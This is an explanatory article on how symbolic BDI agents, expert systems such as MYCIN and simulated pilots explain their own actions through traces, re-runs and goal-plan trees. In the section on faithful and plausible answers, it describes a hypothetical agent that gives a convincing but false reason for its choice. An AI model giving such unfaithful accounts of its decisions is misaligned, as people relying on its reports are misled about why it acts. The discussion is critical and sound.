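# Symbolic AI Agents That Explain Their Own Actions

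## What a symbolic agent is and what counts as explaining an action

A symbolic agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over explicit statements of its goals, plans, rules and beliefs about its surroundings. People can read these statements too, so the program can in principle explain an action by reporting the ones that led to it. A sub-symbolic agent, or learned agent, chooses its actions using numerical parameters fitted to data, as in a neural network, and has no such statements to report.

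Explainable AI tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the field's effort has gone into machine learning, and Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes much less work on explaining autonomous agents. The imbalance is understandable because learned systems are in greater need of explanation. Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, attribute the opacity of learned systems to the lack of any explicit, symbolic representation of knowledge. A trained network contains no entry such as "this customer has missed two payments" that a bank employee could quote when telling a customer why the system turned down a loan. A symbolic agent is easier to explain, though how much easier depends on what one expects of an explanation.

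### One turn of a BDI agent

Much of the research on symbolic agents uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on how people decide what to do. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan set out the technical meanings of the three words in *BDI Agent Architectures*. Beliefs are the agent's information about its environment, other agents and itself. Desires, or goals, are states of affairs to bring about, and intentions are commitments to achieving particular goals. Inside the program, a belief is an entry in a database, and an intention is a stack of plans in progress.

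A BDI agent normally picks its plans from a library that the programmer wrote in advance, because working out a plan from first principles while running takes a great deal of computation. When the agent explains a choice, the only options it can have considered are the ones in that library.

The example used throughout comes from *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues. Jo is an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee, and the agent stands in for Jo. The kitchen has a free machine that makes a "coffee-like substance" and works only with a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee, also for free, but Ann has to be there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee, but Jo needs money to buy it. Jo cares most about getting real coffee rather than the kitchen's product, and less about saving money and walking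 less.

AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, gives every plan the same form: a trigger, then a colon, then a context condition, then an arrow and the body. The coffee agent's library comes out roughly like this:

```
+!getCoffee : staffCardAvailable <- !getStaffCard; goto(kitchen); getCoffee(kitchen).
+!getCoffee : annInOffice        <- goto(office); getPod; getCoffee(office).
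+!getCoffee : haveMoney          <- goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop).

+!getStaffCard : ownCard            <- getOwnCard.
+!getStaffCard : colleagueAvailable <- getOthersCard.
```

The exclamation mark denotes a goal to achieve, and the plus sign means that the goal has just arisen. The first line therefore means that when the agent gets the goal of getting coffee and believes that a staff card is available, it may get the card, go to the kitchen and make coffee there. A new belief can also trigger a plan. In an example from *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011), learning that an artist will play at a venue triggers the goal of booking tickets if the agent likes the artist. One can also draw the library as a goal-plan tree, with getCoffee at the top, the three alternative plans below it, and each plan's actions and subgoals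 below that.

Suppose the agent believes that a staff card is available and that it has money, but has no belief that Ann is in. The interpreter, the program that runs the agent, proceeds as follows.

1. An event arrives, here the new goal getCoffee. The interpreter has already updated the beliefs with whatever the sensors delivered.
2. It retrieves every plan whose trigger matches the event. The three coffee plans match, and the two card plans do not. AgentSpeak's term for the matching plans is "relevant".
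3. It checks the context condition of each relevant plan against the beliefs. The kitchen and shop plans pass and become "applicable"; the office plan drops out.
4. A selection function picks one applicable plan, say the shop, and the interpreter adds it to the agent's intentions.
5. The interpreter executes the next step of an intention, in this case goto(shop), and the cycle begins again. Paying and collecting the coffee follow on later turns.

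If the function had picked the kitchen, the first step would have been the subgoal getStaffCard. A subgoal produces an event, which goes through the same five steps. The resulting plan goes on top of the stack, so the stack always shows which goal the current step serves. Plans can also fail. If Ann leaves for a meeting while the agent is walking to her office, the interpreter drops the office plan and tries another option.

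Two details affect what the agent can later report. First, the agent ruled out the office plan in step 3 because it lacked the belief "Ann is in her office". AgentSpeak as Vieira and colleagues define it treats a missing belief as false, so the agent may report "Ann was not in her office" when it only lacked a belief that she was. Second, the programmer supplies the selection function in step 4, and the language does not prescribe how it chooses. Anyone can read the beliefs behind steps 2 and 3, but the reason for choosing the shop over the kitchen may be only implicit in a few lines of ordinary code.

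A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment. Each agent makes its own choices and can affect what the others can do. The agents often exchange messages. An AgentSpeak agent reads its messages at the start of every cycle and can mark a belief with the name of the agent that supplied it.

### Explanation, trace, justification, prediction

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. For an agent, an explanation of an action X is an answer to "why did you do X?" that tells the recipient something about what caused X. It need not give every cause, since Miller finds that people rarely expect the complete causes of an event and are good at picking one or two out of many. Ciatto and colleagues use "explanation" more narrowly, for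 the explainer's act alone, and treat the recipient's understanding as a separate matter.

"Why" can ask for a process ("how come?") or a reason ("what for?"), a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round only because of a process, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. A BDI agent that went to a shop can answer in either sense. It can give the process, that its selection function returned the third plan, or the reason, that it went to get coffee.

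A trace is the time-ordered record of belief changes, goals, plan selections and actions. For the trip to the shop, it would list the arrival of the goal, the beliefs at that moment, the plans that passed, the one selected and then three actions, probably mixed with unrelated entries. The trace may contain everything a good answer needs, but Miller argues that displaying a causal chain is not explaining, because the recipient might work out an explanation from it but has not been given one. He is concerned with lay users, whereas a programmer looking for a bug may well want only the trace.

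A justification gives reasons why the action was good, and it need not describe how the agent chose it. Suppose the kitchen machine was broken that morning and the agent had no way of knowing. The breakdown justifies going to the shop, but it doesn't belong in the explanation because it didn't affect the agent's decision.

Explanation is more loosely related to prediction. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider for the view that people want explanations partly to predict and control what happens next, so a good explanation ought to help with prediction. But either is possible without the other. Someone who has seen the agent walk to the shop every Tuesday can predict next Tuesday's walk without knowing that Ann teaches on Tuesdays. And "I had money and Ann was out" explains today's trip but isn't enough to predict what the agent will do tomorrow if Ann is in, because the preference between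 office and shop depends on circumstances such as how much money Jo has and how far away each one is.

### Plain, contrastive and counterfactual questions

The question "Why did you go to the shop?" becomes contrastive when the questioner adds "rather than the kitchen". The trip to the shop is the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind, going to the kitchen, is the foil. Whether an answer is useful depends on the foil. "Because I wanted coffee" helps someone who expected the agent to stay at its desk, but not someone who expected it to go to the kitchen, since wanting coffee would have explained that trip just as well.

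Most of the scholars Miller surveys go further and hold that every why-question is contrastive, though the foil is often unstated and the listener has to guess it from tone and context. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers of science, disagree. They think people also ask genuine plain questions, out of curiosity about how some fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. An agent asked a bare "why X?" therefore has to guess the foil if there is one. Otherwise it should give a fairly full account of the causes, which is longer and, on Miller's reading of the evidence, more than people want.

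Winikoff distinguishes counterfactual questions from contrastive ones by what they are about. A contrastive question asks why the agent did what it did rather than some alternative. A counterfactual question is about something that did not happen, such as "What would you have done if Ann had been in?" To answer it, the agent would have to repeat plan selection with one belief changed. Researchers do not use these terms consistently, and some call the foil itself "the counterfactual".

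### Faithful and plausible answers

An explanation is faithful if it cites what produced the action, and plausible if the recipient finds it convincing. An explanation is often both, so a case where it is only one of them helps to show the difference.

Suppose the coffee agent's programmer wrote no preferences, and the selection function takes the first applicable plan in a file that lists the shop first, then the office, then the kitchen. The agent goes to the shop, and the part of the program that composes its answers prints "because the shop has the best coffee". The shop does have the best coffee, and most people would accept that as the reason, but the agent would have gone there even if the coffee were terrible, because the selection function doesn't consider quality. Although it hardly sounds like a reason, the faithful answer is "because I had money and the shop plan comes first in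 my list".

Someone watching the agent might not discover that the answer is false. With the plans in that order, the rule "take the best coffee available" picks the same option as the agent whichever of the staff card, money and Ann are available. Ciatto and colleagues define the fidelity of one model to another by how closely the two perform on the same data, and by that measure the made-up rule is perfect. It stops matching the agent's choices when the shop's coffee gets worse, and the recipient may have been relying on it for months by then.

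Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading the recipient that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than being faithful to its true cause. He also notes that the explainer and the recipient then have different goals, since the recipient asked in order to understand. An explanation designed to produce trust is of little use to someone trying to find out whether the agent deserves it.

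### Why beliefs, desires and valuings

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied how people explain behaviour, and both Miller and Winikoff and colleagues build on his account. People first separate what someone did on purpose from what happened to them. For a stumble they name a cause, such as a loose paving stone. For a deliberate act they can give the actor's reasons, which Malle divides into beliefs, desires and valuings (liking or disliking the action or its outcome). Sometimes they instead cite what lay behind the reasons, such as upbringing or personality, or what made success possible, such as skill. The distinction between reasons and what lay behind them also applies to the agent with the ordered file. If its programmer put the shop first because the coffee there is best, then quality was the programmer's reason and is only part of the history behind the agent's choice.

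People also apply this scheme to things that aren't human. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described what they saw in terms of intentions, emotions and character. Winikoff and colleagues cite more recent studies in which people explained the behaviour of robots by beliefs and desires. So the first advantage of BDI agents for explanation is that the program already runs on the concepts its users think in.

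The second attraction is faithfulness. Miller points out that beliefs and desires may not be what truly causes human behaviour; they are the concepts people use to model one another. The problem is worse for most software, because there is no principled way to say what an arbitrary program believes. AgentSpeak is an exception because it precisely defines what it means for one of its agents to believe, desire or intend something. When the coffee agent reports that it had money, it is referring to "haveMoney", the same entry the interpreter checked in step 3.

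Valuings are harder to fit into the basic BDI model, which represents beliefs and goals explicitly but not preferences, so preferences could end up hidden in the selection function. Winikoff and colleagues therefore annotate each option in the goal-plan tree with its quality, cost and distance (very good, high and the walk to the shop, for instance), and the agent bases its preferences on these annotations. A valuing in this sense is a statement that the agent prefers one available option to another, which is narrower than Malle's meaning. It is faithful only if the selection function actually uses the annotations to choose.

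## Recording decisions and replaying them

By the time someone asks an agent why it acted, the beliefs behind the action may have changed, so the answer has to come from something the agent stored. The agent can store its reasoning steps and read them back, or it can store the situation and make the decision again, and these two methods fail in different situations.

### MYCIN and its critics

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies many if-then rules collected from specialists. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) reports that MYCIN's developers realised early that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith, so they made the program explain its reasoning.

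MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions through further rules or by asking the doctor. The doctor could reply to a question by typing WHY. If the question was whether the organism was rod-shaped, WHY displayed the rule MYCIN was working on: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is evidence that it is Bacteroides. A second WHY moved up a level to the goal that required the organism's identity. HOW went down the chain, listing the rules that had led to a given conclusion.

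These answers are faithful because they show the rules the program used. But *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) reports that such explanations tended not to succeed, and cites William Clancey and William Swartout among their critics. Rule traces contain too much detail about the implementation and too little about the subject or the reasons for the system's design. Clancey's best-known example is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug stains growing teeth, but it doesn't mention teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can judge whether to make an exception for a child who is dangerously ill. MYCIN's explanations seem to have helped its developers more than its intended users, according to *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a wiki page about the agent language GOAL.

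Swartout and Johanna Moore wanted to store the missing reasons before writing the rules. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) describes their method, which was to write down facts about the subject and strategies for solving problems, then have a program automatically build the expert system from them. Johnson thought such methods were hard to apply to simulated fighter pilots, which had to combine perception, planning and fast reactions. Researchers were still working out how to represent a pilot's strategies.

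### Debrief runs the decision again

Johnson's alternative was Debrief, which explains the decisions of a simulated pilot called TacAir-Soar. In a typical mission, the pilot flies a patrol, spots an unknown aircraft on radar, learns from a friendly surveillance plane that the aircraft is hostile, shoots it down and resumes the patrol. Afterwards, the user reads a summary, selects a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and asks for an explanation.

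The pilot runs on Soar, an architecture in which if-then rules do all the processing and select one operator (an action or a step of reasoning) at a time. A state in Soar is a set of attributes with values. Some values, such as the enemy aircraft, are objects with their own attributes. Debrief answers the user's question in five steps.

1. During the mission, it stores each operator that the developer has marked as explainable, along with every attribute that has changed since the last stored event. The developer lists the attributes worth recording but doesn't have to say how the pilot uses them.
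2. When the user asks about an event, Debrief rebuilds the state at that moment from the stored changes.
3. It copies the state into a simulation, disconnects the copy from the pilot's sensors and effectors, and lets the pilot's rules decide again. The pilot should choose the same operator. If it doesn't, the stored state may be slightly too late, because Debrief records the state only after the pilot has selected the operator, which may already have changed something. Debrief then looks for a state between this one and the one before it in which the pilot does choose the operator.
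4. It deletes one attribute and runs the decision again. If the pilot now chooses a different action, the attribute was significant. If a significant attribute is an object, Debrief tests that object's attributes in the same way.
5. It reports the significant attributes and any action that the pilot might have taken instead. In the weapons example, the alternative was to fly towards the enemy and close the distance.

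Debrief needed seven simulated re-runs with altered states to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which of its attributes did. The number is small because Soar learns from each run by storing a new rule, called a chunk, that links the result to the parts of the state that produced it. When a later deletion leaves those parts alone, Debrief can use the chunk instead of running another simulation. Chunks also hold the memory of the mission. A typical run creates several hundred for this purpose, whereas a full trace would record more than 6,000 rule firings.

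Debrief addresses half of the criticism of MYCIN. Its explanations leave out implementation detail because it tests attributes of the situation rather than individual rules, but they still don't give the reasons behind the rules. For example, Debrief can explain the belief that the rules of engagement allowed an attack by citing the aircraft's hostility, its electronic identification and the surveillance plane's confirmation, but it can't explain why the Navy would want that confirmation.

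The method also guards against explanations that cite factors with no effect on the decision. The coffee agent described earlier chose the shop because of its place in the list but cited the quality of the coffee. If the shop's quality rating were one of the stored attributes, deleting it would not change the agent's choice, so Debrief would not cite it. Deleting the belief that the agent had money would make the agent go elsewhere, so Debrief would cite the money. Debrief would still miss the order of the plans, because that order is part of the program and not an attribute of the situation.

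Johnson tested the explanations with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reports that they were extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and building confidence in it. He gives no figures and no comparison with pilots who did not have the explanations. Because the pilots often wanted to question the beliefs that Debrief cited in its answers, Johnson added explanations of beliefs.

### Reasons that deletion cannot find

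Debrief may overlook a reason that depends on something being absent. If the pilot fires because no friendly aircraft is nearby, there may be no attribute to delete. Soar's learning mechanism also can't always trace a result back through such a condition. Johnson's solution is to store an explicit value such as "unknown" wherever information is missing, so the developer has to anticipate which absences will matter.

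A worse problem arises when two reasons are each sufficient for a choice. Suppose the coffee shop accepts cash and cards, the agent goes there if it has either, and today it has both. Debrief deletes the cash, and the agent still goes because it has a card. Debrief then restores the cash and deletes the card, and the agent still goes. Neither deletion changes the choice, so Debrief cites neither the cash nor the card, although the agent would have gone somewhere else if it had neither.

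This failure follows from Johnson's definition, under which a factor is critical if the outcome would have been different without it. Philosophers call it overdetermination when an outcome has more than one sufficient reason. Deleting attributes in pairs would solve the coffee case but not one with three sufficient reasons, and the number of deletions to test grows quickly. With 20 attributes there are 20 single deletions, 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. A trace is more useful here because it would show whether the cash rule, the card rule or both had fired.

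Debrief can't look up the answer in what it has learned, because Soar doesn't let a program inspect its own rules. Johnson describes this restriction as deliberate, reflecting how hard people find it to introspect on their own memory.

### Full Spectrum Command and its successor

Van Lent and colleagues describe Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army captains. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town by giving orders to platoons, and the program breaks each order into smaller tasks. If a platoon is told to clear a building, one squad secures the perimeter while the rest prepare to assault the building, floor by floor and then room by room. The player may not recognise an order by the time it reaches an individual soldier, so in the review after a mission, the player can click on any friendly soldier and choose from a menu of questions about that soldier's platoon.

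The system takes its answers from a log of five kinds of event: a shot, the creation of a unit, a change to a unit, the assignment of a task, and a change in a task's status. A mission lasts 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records. Unlike Debrief, the system never re-runs a decision.

Core and colleagues credit van Lent and colleagues with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence", but none of the five questions on the menu is a why-question. The player can ask what the platoon's mission is, what its status is, how the platoon has divided itself up, how many soldiers it has and how much ammunition is left. By Miller's definition, the answers are not explanations, though they may lead the player to one. A player who learns that the second squad's assault is waiting while the first squad secures the perimeter can probably see why the second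 squad is standing still. The system can't explain why the perimeter comes first, because the task specifies only the order of the steps.

An earlier version also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those questions, partly to keep captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. The second reason is worrying, because removing the questions hid the simulated soldiers' faults from the people in training. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003 but did not mention the explanations in its results.

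Debrief and Full Spectrum Command each worked only with its own AI system. Core and colleagues continued the work by designing an explanation system that developers could connect to different simulations. It keeps the logs and a description of the characters' behaviour in a database, and uses separate components to retrieve answers, phrase them and manage the dialogue. In one application, a negotiation exercise, a student plays a captain who has to persuade a virtual doctor to move a clinic. When the student asks why the negotiation failed, the doctor replies, "I no longer trusted the Captain." By asking a further question, the student learns that the captain lost trust by committing to an attack the doctor did not want.

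Getting the description of behaviour into the database is the difficult part, and the amount of work depends on how the simulation's programmers wrote the behaviour. If they specified goals, preconditions and effects, the explanation system can import them automatically. If they wrote rules, a person first has to annotate them, because the conditions of a rule serve different purposes. Having ammunition is a real precondition for firing, a friendly soldier in the way is a reason to hold fire, and another condition may only stop the rule from firing twice. If they wrote ordinary procedures, somebody has to write the whole description by hand, because a procedure may specify that a soldier throws a grenade into a room before the team enters without recording why.

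An expert can supply the purpose, but developers must then maintain both the procedure and a separate description of it. If a programmer changes the procedure and forgets to update the description, the system will keep giving plausible explanations based on the soldiers' old behaviour. Core and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, also from 2006, separated the explainer from the agent completely. They objected that Debrief depended on one kind of agent and hindered that agent's performance. In their system, a second agent observes the first and reconstructs its situation to answer questions. It draws on the trace, records of the agent's design, and facts about the domain, such as the range of a missile. Taylor and colleagues accepted that this leaves the explainer a step removed from the decision it has to explain.

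### "Why?" questions for BDI programs

A BDI agent avoids much of this import work because its goals, plans and context conditions are already explicit. The first people to use this mostly wanted to find bugs. Hindriks proposed in *Debugging is explaining* (2012) that programmers should be able to ask an agent program why it did something. Winikoff formally defined the questions and answers for a language close to AgentSpeak in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (2017).

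Winikoff took the idea from the Whyline, a tool by Andrew Ko and Brad Myers that answers such questions about ordinary programs. In their tests, the Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight for programmers using Alice, a language for beginners. In Java, novices with the tool debugged about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. Winikoff expected similar benefits for agent programs but had not yet tested the new system with users.

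On Winikoff's account, the answer to "why did you do this?" is an earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented the action. There are usually many such points. The debugger gives the nearest and lets the programmer ask "why?" again about any part of the answer, until the questions reach the goal the programmer set at the start. For a step S in a plan that responds to an event t, the answer has four parts:

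```
why S?   event t arrived
         AND the plan's context condition held
         AND each earlier plan for t did not apply or had failed
         AND each step before S in the plan succeeded
```

If the coffee agent lists its plans in the order shop, office, kitchen, and has no money while Ann is in, a programmer might ask why it took a pod. The answer would be that the agent received the goal of getting coffee, Ann was in her office, the shop plan did not apply because the agent had no money, and the walk to the office succeeded. The part about the shop plan captures the order of the plans, which Debrief would miss. Two sufficient reasons also cause no difficulty if they belong to one context condition, such as "cash or card", because the answer would cite the whole condition.

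Winikoff demonstrates the method on an agent that has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block. Near the end, the agent tries to pick up a second blue block while already holding one, and the action fails. The programmer asks why it tried. Part of the answer is that the agent believed it was not holding the second block, and a further question shows that this had been true from the start. The programmer then sees that the context condition checked only whether the agent was holding the block it was about to pick up, when it should have checked whether the agent was holding any block. The debugger's answers were all correct, but the programmer had to recognize that one of them was the wrong reason for picking up a block.

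The questions determine what the trace must contain.

| Question | What the trace must record |
|---|---|
| Why did you do this? | The triggering event, the beliefs at that moment, the plans that applied, the plan selected and the outcome of each earlier step |
| Why do you believe this? | The step, observation or message that made it true, and when |
| Why didn't you do that? | Enough to show whether the relevant plan did not apply, failed or was never tried |
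| Why did this fail? | The action's result and the condition or error responsible |

Some of these items are easy to forget. In Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, an agent can gain and lose plans while it runs, so the trace must record changes to the plan library. Otherwise the explainer may consider a plan that the agent did not have at the time. An agent can also alternate between intentions, so the entry just before an action may be unrelated to it. Each entry therefore needs the number of its intention. In his definitions, Winikoff assumes that the agent takes the first applicable plan. If the selection function compares prices and distances instead, the trace must include those values.

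Recording all this takes time, which could change the behaviour of an agent that must respond quickly. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, 2017) describes an efficient way to store complete runs, so that a programmer can move backwards through them without running the program again. The same tests passed and failed with recording on as with it off, which is good evidence that recording did not change the agents' behaviour in any way those tests could detect.

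### One trace for developers and users

*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applied this debugging work to the end users of robots. However, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that explanations that rely on debugging features may not help anyone but programmers. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping one trace and describing it at three levels.

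Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, up to a daily limit of ten. Suppose the owner has reached the limit and asks for another. At the implementation level, meant for developers, the account gives the reasoning cycle number, the plan's text, each internal operation and the message the robot sent. At the design level, for software architects, the account is that the robot adopted the goal that its owner has a beer, found no applicable plan, and handled the failure with a plan called "too_much_beer". At the domain level, for the owner, the account is that the robot received a request, found that the daily limit ruled it out and refused.

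Each level has its own events and its own rules about which events explain which. An event at a higher level must correspond to at least one event at the level below. If one higher-level event explains another, the corresponding lower-level events must be linked in the same way. The second requirement helps keep the simpler account faithful by preventing it from containing a causal link that the detailed one lacks.

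So far the framework helps agent developers more than users. The prototype generates the implementation and design levels, but the domain level exists only as a worked example. To generate that level, developers would have to add knowledge of the system's purpose, which the trace does not contain.

A simple explanation can also hide a bug. In Yan and colleagues' published code, the robot refuses only when it has already delivered more than ten beers. It will therefore deliver an eleventh, and when the owner asks for a twelfth, it will apologise that it may not give more than ten a day. An owner who hears this has no reason to suspect a bug. A developer looking into the eleventh delivery can see that the plan's context condition required "not too_much(beer)" and check how the program counts.

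The prototype's explanations leave out some of what its trace records. At the design level, an explanation traces an action to an intention and the intention to a goal, then stops without giving the beliefs that satisfied the plan's context condition. When someone asks why the robot told its owner "too much beer", the prototype answers that an intention had to manage a failed goal, and doesn't mention how many beers the owner had drunk. Yan and colleagues describe their explanation rules as simple and open to improvement. The implementation-level trace already contains the context condition, so an improved version could include it in explanations without recording anything more.

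## Choosing which beliefs, goals and preferences to report

An agent with a complete trace can report far more than anyone wants to hear. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an algorithm picks a few beliefs and goals from the agent's log when somebody asks a question. In the paper's example, a boy opens a window, and his action can be explained by a belief ("he believed someone was outside") or a goal ("he wanted to see who was outside"). These explanations can both be true, so choosing between them requires some other criterion. Two groups of researchers have based the choice on the action's position in the agent's goal-plan tree.

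### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree has two kinds of node. An action has no children, but it has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can do it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. A goal has a type and at least one child, and each child can have a condition. Winikoff defines the tree roughly like this:

```
tree  ::= (action name, precondition, postcondition)
        | (goal name, type, child, child, ...)
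child ::= (condition, tree)
type  ::= all | seq | one | sone | xone
```

This notation represents an AgentSpeak plan as a goal node, so getting coffee from the kitchen is a goal of its own. The plan's steps are the node's children, and the plan's context condition is the node's condition. The node's type determines what the agent does with the children.

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Every child, in any order |
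| seq | Every child, in the order of the list |
| one | One child, chosen from those whose conditions hold |
| sone | The first child in the list whose condition holds |
| xone | One child; the conditions exclude one another, so only one child is ever available |

Nodes of type one, sone and xone are choice nodes. The coffee agent's tree has two of them, getCoffee and getStaffCard:

```
getCoffee (one)
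|- if staffCardAvailable: getKitchenCoffee (seq)
|    |- getStaffCard (one)
|    |    |- if ownCard: getOwnCard
|    |    |- if colleagueAvailable: getOthersCard
|    |- goto(kitchen)
|    |- getCoffee(kitchen)
|- if annInOffice: getOfficeCoffee (seq)
|    |- goto(office), getPod, getCoffee(office)
|- if haveMoney: getShopCoffee (seq)
     |- goto(shop), pay(shop), getCoffee(shop)
```

Actions have preconditions and postconditions as well. For example, getOwnCard requires ownCard and results in haveCard, and getCoffee(kitchen) requires both haveCard and at(kitchen).

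### Five fixed patterns

Maaike Harbers and her colleagues built virtual characters for training exercises, including firefighters and a cook who makes pancakes. They wanted trainees to be able to find out why a character had done something. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, describes five types of explanation, each of which takes an item from a fixed place in the tree. Suppose the coffee agent has just fetched its own staff card and someone asks why.

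| Pattern | What it reports | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 | The goal directly above the action | I wanted a staff card |
| G+2 | The goal two levels above | I wanted coffee from the kitchen |
| B+1 | The belief that allowed the action | I had a card of my own |
| B+2 | The belief that allowed the goal above the action | None, because getStaffCard has no condition |
| Gnext | The next action or goal | I was about to go to the kitchen |

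Harbers and colleagues found that Malle's account doesn't specify when people cite a belief and when they cite a goal, so they asked users which patterns were useful for which kinds of action.

The five patterns produce short answers, but they use only what is above the action in the tree or the step that comes next. None includes the options the agent passed over, so the answers could not include the fact that Ann was out or that the agent had money for the shop. They would not help a colleague who wonders why the agent is settling for the kitchen's coffee.

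### A general rule

Winikoff and colleagues replaced the patterns with a function that takes a question, a tree and a trace, and returns a set of explanatory factors. Winikoff gives a later version as a single formula. Each factor is a desire (D), a belief (B) or a valuing (V), and has a time attached, since beliefs change. If the agent didn't do X, the answer to "why did you do X?" is "I didn't". Otherwise the answer consists of these factors:

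```
D: N           each goal N above X that is not a choice node

B: p           each precondition p of X, and of every action before X,
               unless an earlier step in a fixed sequence achieved p
B: cond(N)     the condition on X and on each goal N above X
B: not cond(M) each option M that was unavailable at a choice above X
               (sone: only options listed before the chosen one;
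                xone: no options)

V: M < N       each option M that was available at a "one" node above X
               where the agent chose N
```

The desires come from the goals above the action, because those are what the agent was trying to achieve. The rule leaves out choice nodes because their children are more informative. "I wanted coffee from the kitchen" already implies "I wanted coffee", so reporting both is unnecessary.

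The answer should include the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, because the agent couldn't have reached the action without them. The rule removes a precondition if one of the agent's earlier actions achieved it and the tree guarantees that this action comes first. For example, if someone asks why the agent made coffee in the kitchen, the preconditions are that it had a card and was in the kitchen. The rule removes both because the agent had just fetched the card and walked to the kitchen. It keeps ownCard, the precondition of fetching the card, which was true before the agent did anything. Under an "all" node, the agent could have done the steps in another order, so the precondition stays in.

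The conditions on the path from the root down to the action explain why each option was available to the agent. Under this rule, an agent explaining a trip to the shop would report that it had money.

All these factors explain how the agent was able to act. To explain why the agent chose this action, the rule uses the options it didn't take. If an option's condition was false, that is part of the reason for choosing another, so an agent that went to the shop reports that Ann was out. The node's type determines how many of these conditions are worth reporting. At a "sone" node, the agent goes down the list and stops at the first option that applies, so the rule leaves out later options, which the agent never considered. At an "xone" node, the condition on the chosen option is enough. If a robot mixes batter by machine when it has a mixer and by hand when it doesn't, "I had no mixer" already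 rules out the machine.

Valuings cover the options that were available. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the explanation includes its preference for the kitchen. Only "one" nodes produce valuings, because the agent chooses between several available options only at those nodes.

### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff works through a case in which the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was not in her office. The question is "why did you do getOwnCard?"

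1. **Desires.** The goals above getOwnCard are getStaffCard, getKitchenCoffee and getCoffee. The first and last are choice nodes, which leaves **D: getKitchenCoffee**.
2. **Preconditions.** The action requires **B: ownCard**. It was the agent's first action, so nothing earlier could have achieved this.
3. **Conditions on the path.** The condition on getOwnCard is ownCard again, which counts only once because the answer is a set. The condition on getKitchenCoffee adds **B: staffCardAvailable**. The other two goals have no conditions.
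4. **Unavailable options.** The agent could have borrowed a colleague's card, so getStaffCard contributes nothing here. At getCoffee, the office was unavailable, which gives **B: not annInOffice**.
5. **Available options.** The agent passed over the colleague's card and the shop, which gives **V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard** and **V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee**.

In English, the six factors are roughly: "I got my own card because I wanted coffee from the kitchen. I had my own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. I preferred using my own card to borrowing a colleague's, and coffee from the kitchen to coffee from the shop."

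Unlike the fixed patterns, the rule accounts for all three sources of coffee. It also includes a factor the recipient hardly needs, since an agent that has its own card has a card available. This happens because the rule compares factors by name and doesn't check whether one follows from another.

More surprisingly, the answer leaves out what many people would say first, that the kitchen machine needs a card. The earlier version by Winikoff and colleagues could supply this because it had an additional kind of factor, called a link, which Winikoff's later formula lacks. A link has the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later". Two actions are linked if the later one needs what the earlier one achieves, and can only come after it. Fetching the card achieves haveCard, which getting coffee from the kitchen requires, so the agent could say that it fetched its card in order to use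 the machine.

It also lacks the earlier version's factor for failed attempts. Suppose the agent sets off for Ann's office, Ann leaves for a meeting before it arrives, and it goes to the shop instead. Ann was in when the agent made its choice, so the office counts as an available option. If the rule ignored the failure, the agent would report that it preferred the shop to the office, although it had tried the office first. Winikoff and colleagues exclude failed options from the comparison and add a factor for them. The agent then explains that it had money, that it prefers good coffee to bad, and that it tried to get pod coffee and failed.

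### Why the agent preferred one option

"I preferred the kitchen to the shop" invites the question of why. Winikoff and colleagues answer it from the annotations on the tree:

| Option | Quality | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | bad | none | from the agent's location to the kitchen |
| Ann's office | good | none | from the agent's location to the office |
| Shop | very good | high | from the agent's location to the shop |

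The distances depend on where the agent starts, so its preferences can change as it moves. A second algorithm compares the annotations and puts the result into English. If quality always comes first, an agent that chose the shop says that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If other attributes can outweigh quality, an agent that chose the kitchen over the shop says that quality matters most to it, but that it accepted poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

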